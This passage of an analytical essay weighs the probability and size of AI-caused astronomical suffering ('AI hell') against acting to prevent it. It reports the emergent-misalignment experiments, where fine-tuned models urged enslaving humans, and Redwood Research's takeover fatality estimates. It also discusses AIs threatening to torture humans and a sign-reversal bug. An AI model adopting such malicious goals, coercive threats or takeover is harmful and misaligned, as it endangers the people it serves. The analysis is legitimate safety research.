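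The calculation considers one size of hell at a time. One could instead let 0.01 × L^(−a) be the chance of a hell of at least L person-years, and suppose the act reduces each of these chances by a millionth of its value. The act is worthwhile if the largest possible hell exceeds 2.5 × 10^15 person-years for a = 0.5, or 10^70 for a = 0.9. For a = 1.1, it never prevents more than about 3.5 seconds of hell on average, however large the largest possible hell is.

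The exchange rate matters again if the act instead requires giving up a year of bliss, which at 300 million to one counts as about a tenth of a second of extreme suffering. At a constant 1 per cent, the act is worthwhile if the "hell" is one person suffering for more than four months. With an exponent of 1.1, it is worthwhile only for hells of up to about 59,000 person-years.

The post gives a single probability for s-risks as a class, so it doesn't show which row applies. To use the first row for astronomical hells, someone has to believe that a hell of 10^30 person-years is as likely as one of 10^8. If they think a hell of 10^20 person-years is a million times less likely than one of 10^10, their exponent is 0.6. For an exponent of 1, they would have to think it is ten billion times less likely.

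The figure of a millionth is also an assumption, and the leverage penalty applies to it, though not to the probability of the hell.

### Whether an AI would keep people suffering

Most goals an AI could have give it no reason to keep people in pain. An AI whose goal was to build as many machines as possible might kill people for their resources or ignore them. DiGiovanni mentions this lack of motive and the lack of direct evidence as general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable, and thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

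A more detailed version of the argument is based on how much information it takes to specify an AI's goals. Describing a world that is good for people takes many thousands of bits, because human wishes are complicated. Describing a hell takes about as many, because the description is much the same with the sign reversed. If developers can't get the good description into an AI, they probably can't get the bad one in by accident either, and the AI ends up with goals that have little to do with people. If they can, they will presumably choose the good one. An accidental hell therefore requires both tools precise enough to give an AI a goal that depends on human feelings and a mistake that reverses that goal.

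Such mistakes happen in ordinary software. DiGiovanni cites a case at OpenAI, where researchers wanted a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible. The bug caused no harm. A similar bug in a far more powerful system would matter only if nobody could correct it in time, so the case shows that a system's goals can be reversed but not that the reversal would last.

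The argument from information also assumes that an AI whose training goes wrong ends up with roughly random goals. Experiments summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* cast doubt on this. Betley and colleagues trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Up to half of their responses were misaligned. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

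The results of the insecure-code experiment suggest that failed training can produce something like human malice, which is far from random, though the models behaved inconsistently and answers in a chat are weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier experiments concentrated on conflict, but its *Model Persona Research Agenda* now treats spite, sadism and a desire to punish as possible sources of deliberate suffering.

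### Routes that need no reversed goal

An AI could also cause great suffering without having that as its goal. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* points out that "keep humans alive" is a much simpler goal than "make humans flourish", and an AI could achieve it while making life unbearable. This partly answers the argument from information, because a bad life takes fewer bits to specify than the exact opposite of a good one. But most lives without flourishing are far from constant agony, so the simpler goal makes mild dystopias more likely than the worst hells.

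Indifference could do more harm if the victims were digital. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI or a civilisation might force digital minds to work, and might also simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals suffer. The size of this risk depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and on whether it is easy to build useful ones that don't suffer.

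Threats are the route most likely to involve deliberate torture. If one AI protects humans, a hostile AI could threaten to torture them unless it gets what it wants, and might carry out the threat to show that it is serious. Refusing ever to give in would remove the incentive to make such threats only if the hostile AI believed the refusal. Human wars often leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have, and DiGiovanni expects that the causes of war between rational people could also cause conflict between AIs.

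*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* also compares competing AIs to Hernán Cortés, who used torture to break the Aztecs' resistance while racing against rival Spaniards. This comparison applies only while humans are useful to AIs. If alignment succeeds, a cruel ruler could still give an obedient AI terrible orders. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with traits that may help people gain power, such as a talent for manipulation.

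These routes differ in how long the suffering would last. An AI judges its plans by its present goals, so it has a reason to make sure that its successors share them. This could keep its goals stable for as long as a hell of billions of years requires. But the suffering can end even if the goals stay the same. A threat loses its purpose once the conflict is over, and forced labour ends if the AI finds a more efficient method. Suffering that is itself the goal could last as long as the AI does, but this is the route that most AIs have the least motive to take. The more likely routes therefore seem to lead to smaller hells. This supports a probability that falls as L grows, but it doesn't show whether the exponent is above or below 1.

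### The case that s-risks are not negligible

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* rejects the idea that people can ignore s-risks as they might ignore Pascal's mugger. It too relies on the number of separate ways that suffering on this scale could come about. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, the risks of cosmic-scale factory farming and lasting tyranny would remain.

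The mechanisms are also familiar from wars, tyrannies, factory farms and wild nature. Technology keeps adding ways to do harm, some of which nobody can foresee. In 1900, hardly anyone could have imagined a nuclear bomb destroying a city in seconds. If the population becomes enormous, a disaster that affects a tiny fraction of it could still have more victims than all of history.

The Center gives no probability and says that nobody can calculate a precise one. Its appeal to causes that people have seen at work is a good reason not to treat the whole class of s-risks like the mugger's story, but it gives less support to an argument that relies on the largest hells. Knutsson points out that a fixed number of beings can suffer only a limited amount compared with what would be possible if someone could create vast numbers of new ones. The largest hells probably all require the ability to create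 those beings, whether they result from tyranny, war or farming, so adding more routes can't raise their combined probability above the probability that anyone ever acquires that ability.

The argument from population size has a similar limit. A larger population makes some s-risk more probable, but perhaps only one in which the suffering is a small part of a mostly happy future.

### What recent estimates rest on

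Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives some of the most detailed recent guesses about what would happen to people if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions. It puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 per cent and the expected death toll at about half of the people now alive. Industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans, accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. Most of the rest comes from violence during the takeover and from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

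The extinction figure is fairly low because even a very slight motive to keep people alive might be enough. Doing so would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. The post puts the probability of such a motive at about 85 per cent, because the AI might care a little itself or might trade with others who do. A reader who found this reasoning sensible could not put the probability of extinction above 10 to 15 per cent.

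Humans have to survive to suffer, so the reader's lower figure implies a higher chance of extinction and a lower chance of an AI hell for existing humans. But survival alone does not make torture likely, especially if the AI keeps people alive because it cares about them.

Redwood Research mentions that an AI could threaten people and carry out the threat, with results worse than death, but gives no probability for this. It estimates about an 8 per cent chance that, after a takeover, AIs that actively want to harm people would cause many deaths. If lasting torture were a hundredth as likely, its probability given a takeover would be 0.08 per cent. But nothing in the estimate supports choosing a hundredth rather than a tenth or a millionth.

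Surveys of experts do not provide the missing probability of AI hell. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if people carry on as usual, and gave five of them more than a 10 per cent chance even with practical countermeasures. But the study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which are far smaller than AI hell.

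A financial loss need not involve any extreme suffering. If each of a million deaths involved a year of extreme suffering, the total would be 10^6 person-years, a hundredth of what the act needs at a constant 1 per cent. Multiplying the experts' 10 per cent by 10^20 person-years would combine the probability of one event with the severity of another.

### Acts that could make a hell more likely

The worked calculation assumes the act lowers the probability of a hell, but many measures could also raise it. DiGiovanni thinks alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from creating vast numbers of suffering minds. It could also give a cruel ruler a more reliable tool, or bring an AI just close enough to human values that a reversed goal would be disastrous. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that aligning only one AI could do more harm than good, because other AIs would then have a reason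 to torture the humans the aligned AI protects.

Preventing extinction also has mixed effects because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk argues, it makes a future in space more likely without reliably making that future better. Knutsson therefore recommends that people generally prevent extinction only by means that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

Suppose the act lowers the probability of the hell by a millionth if it works and raises it by a millionth if it backfires. If it has a 60 per cent chance of working, its average effect is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to work. The table shows how large L must be for the act to be worthwhile.

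| Chance that the act works | 1% at every L | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^8 | 10^16 | 10^80 |
| 60% | 5 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^87 |
| 50.01% | 5 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^117 |
| 50% or less | Never | Never | Never |

A serious chance of backfiring is therefore not enough to defeat the argument. If the probability of a hell stays at 1 per cent whatever its size, an act slightly more likely to help than to harm is still worth taking when the hell would last 10^12 person-years. But if the act's chance of helping is 49.99 per cent, it does harm on average, and the expected harm grows with the size of the hell.

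The opposite possibilities cancel exactly only at 50 per cent, and anyone who relies on exact cancellation needs an argument for it. Symmetry sometimes provides one. For example, any story that connects one breakfast cereal with AI hell works equally well for another. Alignment work lacks this symmetry because it could help and harm through different mechanisms, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the probabilities of help and harm matched to within one part in 10,000. But nobody can estimate them that precisely, so it is also hard to be confident that the work does more good than harm.

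Suppose someone can say only that the act's chance of working is between 45 and 55 per cent. For a hell of 10^12 person-years with a probability of 1 per cent, the act's average effect then ranges from 1,001 person-years of net harm to 999 of net good. If they use the midpoint, 50 per cent, the possible good and harm cancel out and leave a net loss of one person-year, so they should not act. If they had started the range at 46 per cent, the midpoint would be 50.5 per cent and the act would do 99 person-years of net good. Their decision therefore depends on a difference of half a percentage point, which they admit they cannot judge.

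Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, 2025) suggests leaving out the people for whom one cannot tell which option is better and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In the example, this removes the possible victims of the hell and leaves only the person the act makes worse off, so the act is wrong. Someone who accepts the proposal could therefore refuse the act without claiming that good and bad effects cancel exactly. Kollin et al. think the proposal favours helping people in the near future.

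One of the two versions of bracketing can rank an option below another that is worse whatever happens. Both versions can produce circular preferences, although the paper describes a way to stop others from exploiting those preferences. Bracketing also doesn't help someone avoid the argument's conclusion if they have good evidence that an act is more likely to help than to harm.

DiGiovanni's answer to cluelessness is to look for near-term events that could lock the world into a lasting state, such as the creation of an AI that no one can remove. People then need to predict an act's effects only up to that event. But they still need to know which lasting states are more likely to produce hells, which can be very hard to tell.

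The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to find acts with more predictable effects through its work on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to negotiate again before fighting if their first demands clash. The post about AI hell assumes that any reasonably rational AI would adopt such a solution, but the Center has identified reasons one might refuse, such as fear of appearing weak or disagreement over which improvement to use. An AI that expects another round of talks may also demand more in the first, so even these agreements could make conflict more likely if the later talks fail.
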